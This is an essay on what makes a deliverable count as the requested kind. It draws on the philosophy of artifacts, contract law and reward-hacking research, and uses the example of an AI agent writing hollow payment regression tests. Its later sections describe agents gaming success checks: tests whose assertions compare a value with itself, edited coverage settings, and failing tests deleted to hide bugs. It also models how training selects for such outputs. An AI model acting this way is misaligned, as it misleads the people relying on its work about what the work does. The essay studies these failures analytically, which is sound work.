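In *The Essence of Artifacts*, Kelemen and Carey collect psychological evidence that adults give the designer's intended function more weight than an object's looks or current use when they classify artifacts. In one study, adults judged an object with the features of an umbrella to be a lampshade if its creator had intended it as one. In others, they called an object a teapot if someone had made it for tea, even though its owner used it to water flowers.

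Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson got more mixed results in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989). They asked whether having the usual function is enough to make an object a member of a category, and whether an object needs that function to be a member. They first had separate groups of people describe the functions of common artifacts and check that the descriptions brought the right category to mind. Other people checked descriptions of the artifacts' typical appearance, which left 12 usable categories.

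To test whether function is sufficient for category membership, the researchers kept an object's function and changed its appearance. One possible sweater was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, and people wore it over a shirt for extra warmth. Forty participants rated whether each item belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") through 4 ("can't decide") to 7 ("definitely is"). To test whether function is necessary, the researchers kept the appearance and changed the function, using 56 participants. One object was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. In one version it was a holding area for criminals off shore (a related function), and in another it was a temporary shelter for marine animals returning to the wild (a bizarre one). In the "denial" version it collected marine samples under sterile conditions, and nobody could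 go on board.

| What the description changed | Mean rating | Categories rated above the midpoint, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance unusual, function normal | 4.35 | 7 |
| Appearance normal, function related | 5.17 | 11 |
| Appearance normal, function bizarre | 4.67 | 9 |
| Appearance normal, usual function denied | 4.14 | 7 |

Descriptions with both the normal appearance and the normal function averaged about 6.5. Malt and Johnson conclude that the usual function is neither sufficient nor necessary for category membership. In five categories participants tended to reject things that had the function, and in seven they leaned towards accepting things that were described as lacking it.

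A mean of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide", so the denial items are better evidence that people hesitated to exclude such objects than that they confidently included them. The sampling vessel also travels over water carrying equipment, which many people would count as part of what boats do. Malt and Johnson anticipate this objection and reply that if the function of a boat is to carry any sort of object above water, then rafts and life preservers have it too. Defining the function that broadly helps defend the claim that it is necessary for being a boat, but makes it less plausible that it is sufficient.

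Kelemen and Carey defend intended function against an example from Malt and Johnson's longer 1992 article. Participants read about a rubber sphere, hitched to a team of dolphins, that was manufactured to carry people over water, and they did not judge it to be a boat. Kelemen and Carey suggest that the participants didn't believe anyone would design such a thing for that purpose when much better boats exist. On this view, people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object, and infer its intended function partly from its form. This is a good reply to the experiments on sufficiency, but it helps less with the denial items, where participants were told the purpose and still didn't clearly exclude the object.

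Steven Sloman and Barbara Malt went further in 2003, arguing that people don't attribute essences to artifacts at all. Malt and Johnson had already noted that people are more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about a puzzling artifact than about a puzzling animal or substance. If that is right, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a borderline file is a regression test.

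In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described another source of disagreement, arguing that some concepts have two standards for membership, one descriptive and one normative. Someone who runs experiments for a living is a scientist by the descriptive standard, but if she has no interest in finding out what is true, people may also say that she isn't really a scientist. "Regression test" may work the same way. An engineer who looks at the hollow file and says "these aren't tests" may know that the test runner counts fifty of them. She would mean that they fail the normative standard, and a colleague who replied that they are tests could be right by the descriptive one.

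### Bad, broken, fake, or something else

Calling a deliverable "not a real test suite" can therefore express several different complaints, and the remedy depends on which one is meant.

A bad regression test is still a regression test, but it does its job poorly. The hollow `test_refund` is a bad test, if it is a test at all. A more typical bad test might compare the balance correctly after a refund of 30 but never try a refund larger than the original charge. The company can ask for that test to be improved because it already checks something.

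A broken test would do its job if not for some defect. Suppose a test correctly compares the balance with 70, but the test runner never finds it because of a typo in the file's name. Like the jammed can-opener, the test fails to do what it is for, which is catching refund errors. Renaming the file would fix it.

On Baker's view, as Koslicki describes it, an artifact that fails to perform its function has malfunctioned only if that function is physically possible and a competent user is operating the artifact in the intended conditions. A car that has run out of petrol has not malfunctioned, and neither has an amulet that fails to ward off evil spirits. By the same standard, a payments test that needs a connection to the bank's test server does not malfunction when an engineer runs it on a train without internet access.

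A fake is something that its maker intends others to mistake for a member of the kind. This sets it apart from Bloom's show boat, whose maker can be quite open about it. The following test might be a fake:

```python
def test_refund_reduces_balance():
    payment = charge(card="test-card", amount=100)
    refund(payment, amount=30)
    assert payment.balance == payment.balance
```

The last line compares the balance with itself, so it passes whatever the balance is. A tired programmer who meant to type 70 could write this by accident and produce a bad test. Someone else could write the same line on purpose, so that a reviewer would see an assertion and move on. On Thomasson's account, only the first was trying to make a regression test, so two identical files could belong to different kinds. That difference matters to a company deciding whether to trust the author again, but it doesn't affect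 whether the file protects the company's refunds.

An AI agent's intention may be hard to establish or may not exist in any ordinary sense, so it is safer to say what the line fails to check than to call it a fake.

An output may not belong to the requested kind at all. A page of prose explaining which refunds someone ought to test is not a set of regression tests, even if the advice is good. Damage can also make something stop belonging to its kind. Güngür distinguishes a malfunctioning chair from one beyond repair, which is no longer a chair. Likewise, if a faulty transfer reduced a test file to random characters, the result would no longer be a test file.

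### Why membership is not enough for acceptance

The leaking cup and the misnamed test file suggest a general argument about requests:

1. A thing can have a function that it cannot perform.
2. A thing that cannot perform the function of a kind may still belong to the kind, either because it has that function or because it is the largely successful product of an intention to make such a thing.
3. So a useless thing can belong to the kind that someone requested.
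4. Someone who requests a deliverable normally wants it to perform its function.
5. So belonging to the requested kind is not enough to make a deliverable acceptable.

The jammed can-opener keeps its function and, as Koslicki notes in *Artifact Kinds, Functions, and Capacities*, still belongs to its kind, which supports the first two premises. Cummins would reject the first premise because he ascribes functions only to things that can perform them. But the argument doesn't need that premise if membership depends on the maker's intention, as Thomasson holds.

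The word "normally" in the fourth premise allows for exceptions. A furniture shop may order a chair for its window and never let anyone sit on it. Even then, the shop wants a chair that will look good in the window, so being a chair is not enough.

A critic of the second premise can appeal to the minimum of success that Thomasson requires. The clay on the walls is not a cup because the attempt failed too badly. Catching faults may be so central to regression tests that a file which catches hardly any has also failed too badly to count as one, and is more like the splattered clay than the leaking cup. The leaking cup still has a recognisable shape, but it is less clear what would make a file a test if it can't detect anything. On this view, the company can reject the fifty hollow tests without any further standard, because they are not regression tests.

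The critic may be right about some outputs. Fifty empty functions would be very hard to defend as regression tests. The hollow payments tests are a less clear case, since they would still fail if the refund code crashed. So the third step may need a weaker form, in which members of a kind can be nearly useless but perhaps not entirely useless.

The conclusion still holds after this change. Suppose a suite catches one realistic fault in ten. It would meet any plausible minimum for being a set of regression tests, but a company that handles other people's money would still be right to reject it. If the critic raised the minimum to what this company needs, no set of regression tests could be bad, because a suite that fell short wouldn't count as one. The same file could also be a set of regression tests for a small charity but not for a bank, merely because the bank needs more from it. We don't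 use the names of artifacts this way, and would instead say that the bank needs better tests.

An object may not need to belong to the kind to be accepted, either. Malt and Johnson imagine a person who has to provide economical outdoor seating for several people and builds a six-foot-high platform with seats, an awning and a rope ladder. They expect that many people would refuse to call it a bench. A group of agile birdwatchers might still be happy with it. A park that wanted somewhere for elderly visitors to rest would not be, even though the platform fits the stated function, which doesn't specify who will sit there.

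Naming a kind in a request is still useful because it affects which complaints are fair. An anvil can hold a door open, but Koslicki points out that this does not make anvils a kind of doorstop, and nobody would criticise an anvil for being a poor doorstop. A company that asks for regression tests can fairly complain that `test_refund` ignores the balance, even if its request never mentioned balances, because programmers expect such tests to compare results. It would have much less to complain about if it had asked for fifty functions that call the payments module without crashing. Naming the kind helps only to the extent that the company and the agent mean roughly the same thing by "regression test".

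## Whose purpose decides what was requested

Several people may have different purposes for the same payments tests. The manager who typed the request may want a file to show an auditor, while the engineers who will run the tests want to know when they have broken something. The developer trained the agent to be useful to customers in general. Training may also have given the agent a function of its own, such as passing success checks.

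Even when a person makes an artifact, philosophers disagree about whose purpose determines its function. As *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes, some think the designer's intentions do, and others look to the practices and goals of its users. When an AI agent writes a file, it is also unclear who the designer is.

### Artifacts without authors

People often define artifacts as the intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact has an author. In *Artifacts Without Authors*, Irmak (2024) argues that generative AI has produced artifacts that nobody authored. If Irmak is right, an AI-generated file of tests could be an artifact without having an author whose intention could give it a function.

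Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the opposite view, which is also part of Thomasson's account: nothing belongs to an artifact kind unless someone intended to make a thing of that kind and succeeded. Juvshik argues that this holds even for automated production, an apparent counterexample. In a frozen yogurt factory, machines measure, heat, mix and cool the ingredients, and nobody forms an intention about any particular tub. But the people who built the factory built it to make frozen yogurt, so they indirectly intend to make it. If a sufficiently sophisticated AI ran the factory and had intentions of its own, the intention would be direct.

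Mass production raises a similar problem. In an example from Hilary Kornblith, Harry makes carabiners in a factory but has no idea what they are for. Juvshik answers that "maker" can mean someone who designed a thing, assembled it or guided its assembly. Harry only assembles the carabiners, and it is their designer's intention that makes them carabiners.

The agent is only partly like Harry, and the company only partly like the designer, because a carabiner's designer decides its shape before Harry touches the metal. The company decided only that it wanted regression tests, and the agent chose which faults to look for and what to compare.

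*The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) distinguishes type intentions from token intentions. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil adopted a law that ChatGPT had written from a councillor's 49-word prompt. The councillor had a type intention, to create a law, but no token intention behind the particular words. Likewise, the company has a type intention to get regression tests but no token intention about the balance in `test_refund`. Juvshik's condition mentions only the kind, so a type intention may be enough to satisfy it. But if authorship requires deciding what the work contains, Irmak may also be right that the file has no author.

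Vlaad (2024), in *A portrait of the artist as a young algorithm*, suggests that an image generator's developers and the person who writes the prompt are joint authors of some of its images. That may be a good way to distribute credit, but it doesn't help to decide whose purpose to follow when the developers and the prompt writer wanted different things.

Juvshik briefly considers learning algorithms that are more than simple programs but do not have intentions of their own. One option is that their output isn't an artifact of any kind until somebody appropriates it. People can make driftwood into a wine rack by taking it home and using it as one, without changing its shape. Juvshik explains Post-it notes similarly. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong adhesive and got a weak one, and about ten years later Art Fry had the idea of putting it on paper.

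On this view, the agent's file would become regression tests when the engineers adopted it as such. But Juvshik thinks appropriation will probably fail if the object performs the intended function very badly or not at all, as when someone tries to appropriate a tree branch as a combustion engine. Fifty hollow tests might therefore count as regression tests, though bad ones, if a programmer wrote them, but not if they needed the engineers to appropriate them.

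The company doesn't need to settle any of this before it complains. Its request had a purpose before the file existed, and the company can judge the file by that purpose whether or not the file has an author.

### The developer's purpose

A developer's purpose may also explain how an output can be right or wrong. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model has a proper function because its designers intended it to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. A thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it shows the correct temperature because someone designed it to show the correct temperature.

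The same article describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive automated messages from a bank. No employee has either man in mind when a message goes out. "Samuel" still refers to one of them, because the bank's programmers set up a general system and that Samuel filled in a form.

The developer of an agent is in a similar position. It presumably intends the agent to produce whatever the customer asks for, within limits, so its purpose and the customer's usually don't compete. They can conflict when a request falls outside those limits, or when training has rewarded something that neither the developer nor the customer wanted.

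### Whether use is enough

Rabanos and Spaić think that an artifact doesn't need an author's intention, because use can give it a function. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and adopts it as law. The chief settles disputes by it, and children learn from it how to behave. Then a member of the tribe discovers that the letters came from a thousand cats walking on typewriters, while a person collected whatever happened to make sense. He tells the tribe that it has no law. On Rabanos and Spaić's account he is mistaken, because the tribe's use of the book made it law.

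Juvshik has moved some way towards this view. His later paper, *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, allows an artifact to belong to a kind because its maker intended it to, because a social group accepts it as a member, or both. It discusses Marcel Scheele's example of the figure-eight, a metal device that manufacturers designed for abseiling (descending a rope). Climbers also began to use it for belaying (holding the rope that protects a partner). Some think this slightly too risky, but most do it anyway, and some manufacturers now sell the device for both purposes. Scheele concludes that it has become a belaying device.

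A single use is much weaker evidence. Solís (2025), in *Artifacts’ Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects*, gives the example of the ice axe Ramón Mercader used to kill Trotsky. On the view that makers' intentions are essential, Mercader used the axe as a weapon but did not turn it into one. Solís criticises that view for also making it too easy to create new kinds. If anyone can invent a kind and appropriate an unaltered object as its first member, someone could apparently create a "not-thair", a thing whose essence is that nobody made a chair out of it.

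How people use an object can explain what it is for now, but it is a poor guide to what someone requested. Suppose the engineers throw the hollow tests away and the finance department shows them to an auditor every year. Impressing auditors may then become the file's function, but that wouldn't show that the company got what it asked for. If later use always determined what was requested, a deliverable could never fail, because the recipient could always find another use for it.

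The law and climbing examples also differ in whether using something can make it work. A rule can work as law because people follow it. A belaying device has to hold a falling climber, and the figure-eight became popular for belaying because it already applied enough friction to the rope. The payments tests are more like the figure-eight, since a team that trusts `test_refund` doesn't make it detect a wrong balance by trusting it.

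End users still matter, because the requester usually wants the deliverable for them. A manager who asks for tests that engineers will run has made the engineers' needs part of the request. If the manager asks only for something to show an auditor, the engineers may have good reason to object to the manager's priorities, but an agent that provides it hasn't misunderstood the request.

### How far up the chain to go

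Suppose, then, that the requester's purpose decides. The company has a chain of purposes. It wants a test that compares the balance with 70 to catch refund faults. It wants to catch refund faults to keep payments safe, and it wants safe payments to keep its customers and make a profit. All of these are honest answers to "What are the tests for?", but they lead to different judgments of the same file.

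| Purpose treated as the function | A bad suite that would count as a success | A good suite that would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Running the module's lines | Fifty calls that assert nothing | Twenty sharp tests of charges and refunds |
| Keeping payments safe | A hollow suite in a year when nobody breaks the code | A suite that exposes a fault which the engineers then ignore |
| Making a profit | A hollow suite at a company whose sales are booming | An excellent suite at a company that loses its largest customer |

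An agent can achieve a function defined at too low a level without being of any use to the company, while success at one defined at too high a level depends mostly on things the agent was never asked to influence. A high-level function also seems to permit far too much. An agent that treats safe payments as its task might rewrite the payments module or switch off refunds, though the company asked only for tests.

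Philosophers of biology discuss this problem using the example of a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In its natural surroundings, these are usually flies. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog's detector is for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things. Where the two always occur together, catching one means catching the other, so the frog is equally likely to survive whichever one its detector is for.

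Karen Neander separated this from the problem of levels in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995). Suppose a mutation changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets the animal live at higher altitudes. Natural selection favoured the mutation for all of these effects. Neander proposed judging a part by its most specific function, the lowest one in the chain that belongs to the part as a whole. A heart that pumps well in an animal bleeding to death is not defective, even though the blood isn't reaching the organs. By this standard, the function of the frog's detector is to detect small dark moving things.

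Millikan instead asks what the rest of the frog needs from the detector's signal. The frog's stomach needs food, so the signal is supposed to indicate food. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal is wrong on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

Fodor's problem applies directly to the agent's own function. If every test file that passed the check in training also caught faults, the training history alone may not determine whether the agent's behaviour is for passing checks or for catching faults. A human requester can distinguish the two even if they have always occurred together, and the agent can ask her which she wants. But asking doesn't remove the problem of levels, because she wants both the tests to catch faults and the company to make a profit.

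Neander's and Millikan's answers both help here, and they roughly agree about the payments tests. The most specific thing the suite does as a whole is expose faults, and the engineers need its failures to indicate faults. But Neander's rule depends on how finely we divide the deliverable. A single line of a test may have no more specific function than calling `refund`, and the hollow tests do that too. It is safer to start from the needs of whoever will use the deliverable next.

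### The level that the requester delegated

Another proposal is that a deliverable's function is the highest purpose the requester delegated, and that she remains responsible for every purpose above it in the chain. When the company asked for regression tests, it delegated catching faults but kept the decisions about when to release software, how to repair the module and whether to be in the payments business.

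The proposal explains why the same chain can lead to different answers on different occasions. If the company had written "make refunds safe, and change whatever you need to", repairing the module would be part of the job, and excellent tests alone would not be enough. The proposal also matches what people usually think is fair, since we don't blame a tester for a fault she reported and her manager ignored.

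Besides the wording of the request, the evidence of what the company delegated includes which files the agent has permission to change, who will do the next step and what the company's engineers usually mean by such a request. If the agent can read the payments module but not edit it, the company has probably not delegated repairs. Without this other evidence, a critic could seriously object that defining the request as whatever the company delegated is circular. The evidence will sometimes not settle what was requested, and then there may be no answer until someone asks.

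Purposes above the delegated level also matter. An agent that can write only twenty tests has to decide whether a duplicated refund is more important to catch than a spelling mistake in a receipt. Both are faults, so the agent can't decide from the purpose of catching faults and has to know that the company wants to avoid losing money. The proposal therefore works better if the delegated purpose determines what the deliverable must do, and the agent uses the higher purposes to choose between ways of doing it. If those purposes show that the request is a mistake, the agent should tell the requester rather than do something else.

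### When the description and the purpose conflict

The company's request for 50 passing tests with 90% coverage describes a deliverable but not its purpose. In UK commercial law, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 sets separate standards for description and purpose. Under section 13, goods sold by description must match that description. Under section 14(3), goods must be reasonably fit for a particular purpose if the buyer has made that purpose known to a seller who deals in such goods.

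Goods can meet one standard and fail the other. In *Arcos v Ronaasen* (1933), a buyer ordered wooden staves half an inch thick for making barrels. Most were slightly thicker, and the House of Lords allowed the buyer to reject them even though they would have made good barrels. Parliament later restricted a business's right to reject goods over such slight differences. In *Ashington Piggeries v Christopher Hill* (1972), herring meal in a feed for mink contained a substance that poisoned the animals. The judges held that the meal matched its description because it was still herring meal, but they held the feed's seller liable because the feed was unfit for mink.

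A harder problem arises when the customer prescribes a method that doesn't produce the required result. The energy company E.ON hired MT Højgaard, a Danish contractor, to design and install the foundations for the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm. The contract required the contractor to follow J101, an international standard for such structures, and required the foundations to have a lifetime of 20 years. An error in a J101 equation made the connections between the parts of each foundation look about ten times stronger than they were. The connections began to slip soon after the contractor finished. The repairs cost €26.25 million, which Estates Gazette's *Construction contracts* also gives as the sum in dispute.

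The courts disagreed about who should pay. The trial judge found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent, as Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* reports, but still held it responsible. According to Gowling WLG's *breach of contract despite absence of negligence*, the contractor had used appropriate skill and followed J101, but the error in the standard was no defence because the foundations plainly would not last 20 years. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, distinguishing between designing something to last 20 years and promising that it will. It also noted that people in the industry knew J101 didn't guarantee that lifetime.

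In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.On Climate & Renewables* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's result. Lord Neuberger wrote that where a prescribed design cannot meet the prescribed criteria, courts generally hold that it is "the contractor who can be expected to take the risk", because the contractor agreed to both. The contract also called its technical requirements minimums and left the contractor to identify where the work needed something stricter. So the two requirements didn't really contradict each other, because MT Højgaard could have met both by making the connections stronger than J101 demanded.

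If the company had asked for 50 tests with 90% coverage that would also catch errors in refunds, then by the same reasoning the numbers would be a minimum. The agent could not use them to justify delivering 50 tests that failed to catch those errors.

But the case doesn't establish that purpose always takes priority. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) notes that under other contracts, the performance criteria might apply only to the parts of the design that the customer hasn't prescribed. Hill Dickinson, another law firm, adds in *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON* that the customer may bear the risk of a faulty specification if the contract contains no performance criteria. The law also doesn't imply a promise of fitness for purpose where the buyer doesn't rely on the seller's skill, or where relying on it would be unreasonable.

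Reliance seems the most useful of these ideas for people who delegate work to agents. A manager who asks for "regression tests for payments" relies on the agent to know what makes them work, so she can fairly complain if they don't. An expert who dictates all fifty tests line by line relies on it for little more than typing. If those tests are useless, the fault is mostly hers, although she might still have expected the agent to warn her.

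The analogy is limited because contract law mainly decides who pays after something has gone wrong. MT Højgaard could have priced that risk into its bid, but an agent cannot pay for anything. An agent can often ask before it delivers, though, and asking would have helped a great deal at Robin Rigg if anyone had noticed the error in time.

### What developers tell their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider underlying goals and unstated standards. If Claude cannot find a legitimate way to make a failing test pass, Anthropic wants it to report that rather than cheat. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include a section headed "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", which says a model should consider the intent and context of a request as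 well as its wording. Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers would hardly meet the intent of "make these tests pass", even though it satisfies the wording.

Both companies therefore reject the narrowest reading of a request, and Anthropic also rejects the broadest by warning against reading too liberally. This position is close to the proposal about delegation. The rules are evidence of what the developers intend, but not of what their models do, because training may have rewarded something else.

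Suppose the company asked for 50 passing tests, but one good test fails because a bug in the payments module allows refunds larger than the original charge. The agent could delete the test or weaken it until it passes, which would satisfy the description and hide the bug. It could repair the module, which the company didn't ask it to do. Or it could deliver 49 passing tests and one failing test, with a note explaining that the failure exposes a real fault. The file would not match the description, but the company would know why and could decide whether to fix the module or change the request.

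## Hollow compliance and why checks on form produce it

Hollow compliance means passing the success check without performing the requested function, regardless of what the agent knew or wanted. An agent can deliver the same hollow file through carelessness or by deliberately gaming the check.

### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures look similar, and some of them need intent.

| | What happens to the payments tests | Does it need intent? |
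|---|---|---|
| Hollow compliance | Fifty tests reach 90% coverage and compare nothing | No |
| Honest incompleteness | The agent delivers twenty good tests and says that it didn't finish the rest | No, but the agent has to report the gap accurately |
| Malfunction | A test compares the balance correctly, but a typo stops the test runner from finding it | No |
| Tampering with the check | The agent changes the coverage settings so that they ignore the refund code | Usually, though an agent could do it by accident |
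| Deliberate literalism | The agent works out that the company wants refund errors caught, and delivers only what the wording demands | Yes |

These categories overlap. If the agent wraps every comparison in error-handling code that accidentally suppresses test failures, the tests malfunction. They are also hollow, because they run the right lines and always pass. Deliberate literalism can produce hollow compliance, but it can also produce something useful if the wording of the request happens to fit its purpose.

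Whether incomplete work is honest depends on what the agent reports. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies instructions about process, such as an auditor's demand that an agent open each file individually without a script. The gap is the rate at which agents say they complied minus the rate at which logs of their actions show that they did. An agent that admits to skipping files adds nothing to this gap. Similarly, if an agent hands over fifty hollow tests with a note saying they detect only crashes, the tests still get past an automatic check, but they won't mislead an engineer who reads the note.

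Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish gaming within an evaluation system from degrading the system itself, and conjecture that agents move from one to the other above some capability level. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider the line between gaming and tampering imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if it accounted for its effects. The distinction still matters when fixing a check, because a stricter coverage rule may stop an agent from gaming the old one but won't help if the agent can edit the rule.

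Whether a check works does not depend on the model's intent. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in 2025 that a measurement becomes invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was doing so. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on earlier theory to reach a similar conclusion, that the gap between a measure and the real goal is a property of the measure, not of the intent of whatever optimises it.

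### How selection produces it

Hollow compliance can arise in four steps:

1. The success check accepts a certain set of outputs.
2. Some outputs in that set do not perform the function.
3. Those outputs are often cheaper to make than the ones that do.
4. Anything that selects outputs for passing then favours the cheaper ones.

An agent needs only the names of two functions and some valid arguments to write the hollow `test_refund`, but for the better test it also has to work out that the balance should be 70. The selection in the fourth step doesn't require anyone to prefer a hollow output. It may be training, a developer choosing the model with the highest score, or an agent trying repeatedly until something passes.

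Checks on form are especially vulnerable to hollow compliance because an agent can reproduce the form without doing the work that normally comes with it. But faking the work isn't always easier than doing it. If a task asks for a function that adds two numbers, the agent can write the addition more easily than fake it, so even a weak check will mostly yield working code.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) proves that if a reward depends on surface features and carries no penalty for abstaining, the best policy is to stay non-committal. In its legal reasoning experiment, training made the model's answers longer, with more citations and jargon, but they never committed to a conclusion. The reward rose on 84 held-out cases, but the model's real performance did not.

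Wang and Huang's theorem covers the less extreme case in which an agent does some of the real work. They assume that an output has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent divides limited effort among them. The requester gives quality *i* a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour to a degree λ, between 0 and 1. The agent behaves as if the weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation rewards the quality with weight rᵢ, and only (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation omits it. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the omitted qualities, a version of a 1991 result about employees by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

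Suppose the company cares equally about how much code the tests run and how well they compare results, but checks only the first. Suppose also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that all the weights wᵢ and rᵢ are 1. The company would want the agent to split its effort evenly between the two. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on coverage, and with λ = 0.9, it spends 99%.

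Wang and Huang call this distortion a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". The theorem proves only that some loss remains, and it may be small. In the example, the company loses about 5% of the attainable value when λ is 0.5 and about 23% when it is 0.9. The model also assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve another, but an agent that reads the refund code closely to cover it may notice what to compare.

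### A toy model of selection

A toy model with invented numbers shows how quickly selection can change what an agent delivers. At the start, 5% of its outputs are hollow passes, 20% are genuine passes and 75% are failures. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Effort costs 0.3 for a genuine pass and 0.1 for anything else, so the reward minus effort, r, is 0.9 for a hollow pass, 0.7 for a genuine one and −0.1 for a failure. Each training step multiplies the share of type *i* by exp(ηrᵢ) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After t steps,

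pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0) exp(ηtrᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(0) exp(ηtrⱼ),

where η, the learning rate, is 0.1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a rule of this form for training that rewards high scores and penalises large changes in the model's behaviour. They compare the process to natural selection.

The number of hollow passes per genuine pass is 0.25 × exp(0.02t). If both kinds took equal effort, the exponent would be zero and hollow outputs would stay at 20% of passes, but they would still grow from 5% to nearly 20% of all outputs as the failures disappeared. With the effort gap of 0.2, the shares change as follows.

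| Training steps | Failures | Genuine passes | Hollow passes | Hollow share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 50 | 4% | 57% | 39% | 40% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| 200 | Almost none | 7% | 93% | 93% |

The genuine share rises to about 59% near step 41, then declines, and after about step 139 it is lower than before training. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would see steady improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a similar pattern can occur with methods that choose among a model's outputs without retraining it. Under quite general conditions, as the pressure on the measure increases, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once.

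The model also shows why an audit of a check can go out of date. At the start, the check passes 5 of every 80 bad outputs and rejects no good ones, so Gupta and Joshi's J is 0.94. By step 50, about 91% of the remaining bad outputs are hollow passes, and J has fallen to 0.09. The check hasn't changed, but training has removed most of the bad outputs it could catch.

Rad and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that as long as J is above zero, errors in the check slow training but do not change where it ends. They trained a small language model to write Python, added artificial errors to its rewards, and found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But their analysis assumes that every type of wrong output has the same chance of passing. A hollow test file passes every time, so selection can favour it. They acknowledge that the error rates may change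 during training, and in the toy model that change causes the damage.

The toy model's exponential rule comes from an equation that *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes as an idealisation. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common of two equally rewarded types gains on the rarer one. If both types took equal effort, hollow outputs would therefore lose ground to genuine ones, which start out four times as common. If an agent's passes were mostly hollow at the start, hollow outputs would gain instead. The proof also implies that any type with less than the highest reward eventually dies out, so the effort gap would still favour hollow outputs in the end, though perhaps much later than in the table.

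The rule cannot create a type of output that the agent never produces. Real training affects many tasks at once, so a shortcut learned on one task may appear on another. The model also leaves out anyone who might read the outputs and repair the check during training.

Many training rewards don't penalize effort, but hollow attempts still get a higher average reward if they pass more reliably than genuine ones. If hollow attempts always pass and genuine ones pass 80% of the time, the gap in average reward is again 0.2. Genuine payments tests might well pass less often, because some will expose existing bugs.

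### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is roughly the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts anything that scores at least some threshold c on M. A 90% coverage requirement sets such a threshold.

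- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Among many test suites, the one with the highest coverage probably owes part of its lead to something other than quality.
- Extremal: selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Going from 40% to 70% coverage may mean testing refunds for the first time, while going from 97% to 100% may mean testing how the module prints its version number.
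- Causal: someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Careful programmers write tests that cover a lot of code and also catch faults, but adding bare function calls raises coverage without making anybody more careful.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's use of the metric.

Regressional effects are unavoidable with any inexact metric, but their size varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scorers. Hollow compliance probably resembles the second case, because an output fitted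 to the check can have a perfect score and almost no value.

The hollow payments tests are most clearly a causal effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example in which longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, adversarial effects were not expected because the models of the time were too weak. NIST has since described models that modified the tests or the scoring code during evaluations.

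Whether a trained agent's hollow tests also count as adversarial depends on whether the agent has goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the effects of incentives in the adversarial category and call them "cobra effects", after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. If training gives an agent the goal of passing, its hollow tests belong in that category. If the agent has no goals, training is just selection by the developer, and the other three effects are enough to explain them.

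### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns (a different J from Gupta and Joshi's). Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

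J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one reward but is a loss under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, where each reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. Neither reward may give every policy in the set the same value. Under these conditions, a proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically.

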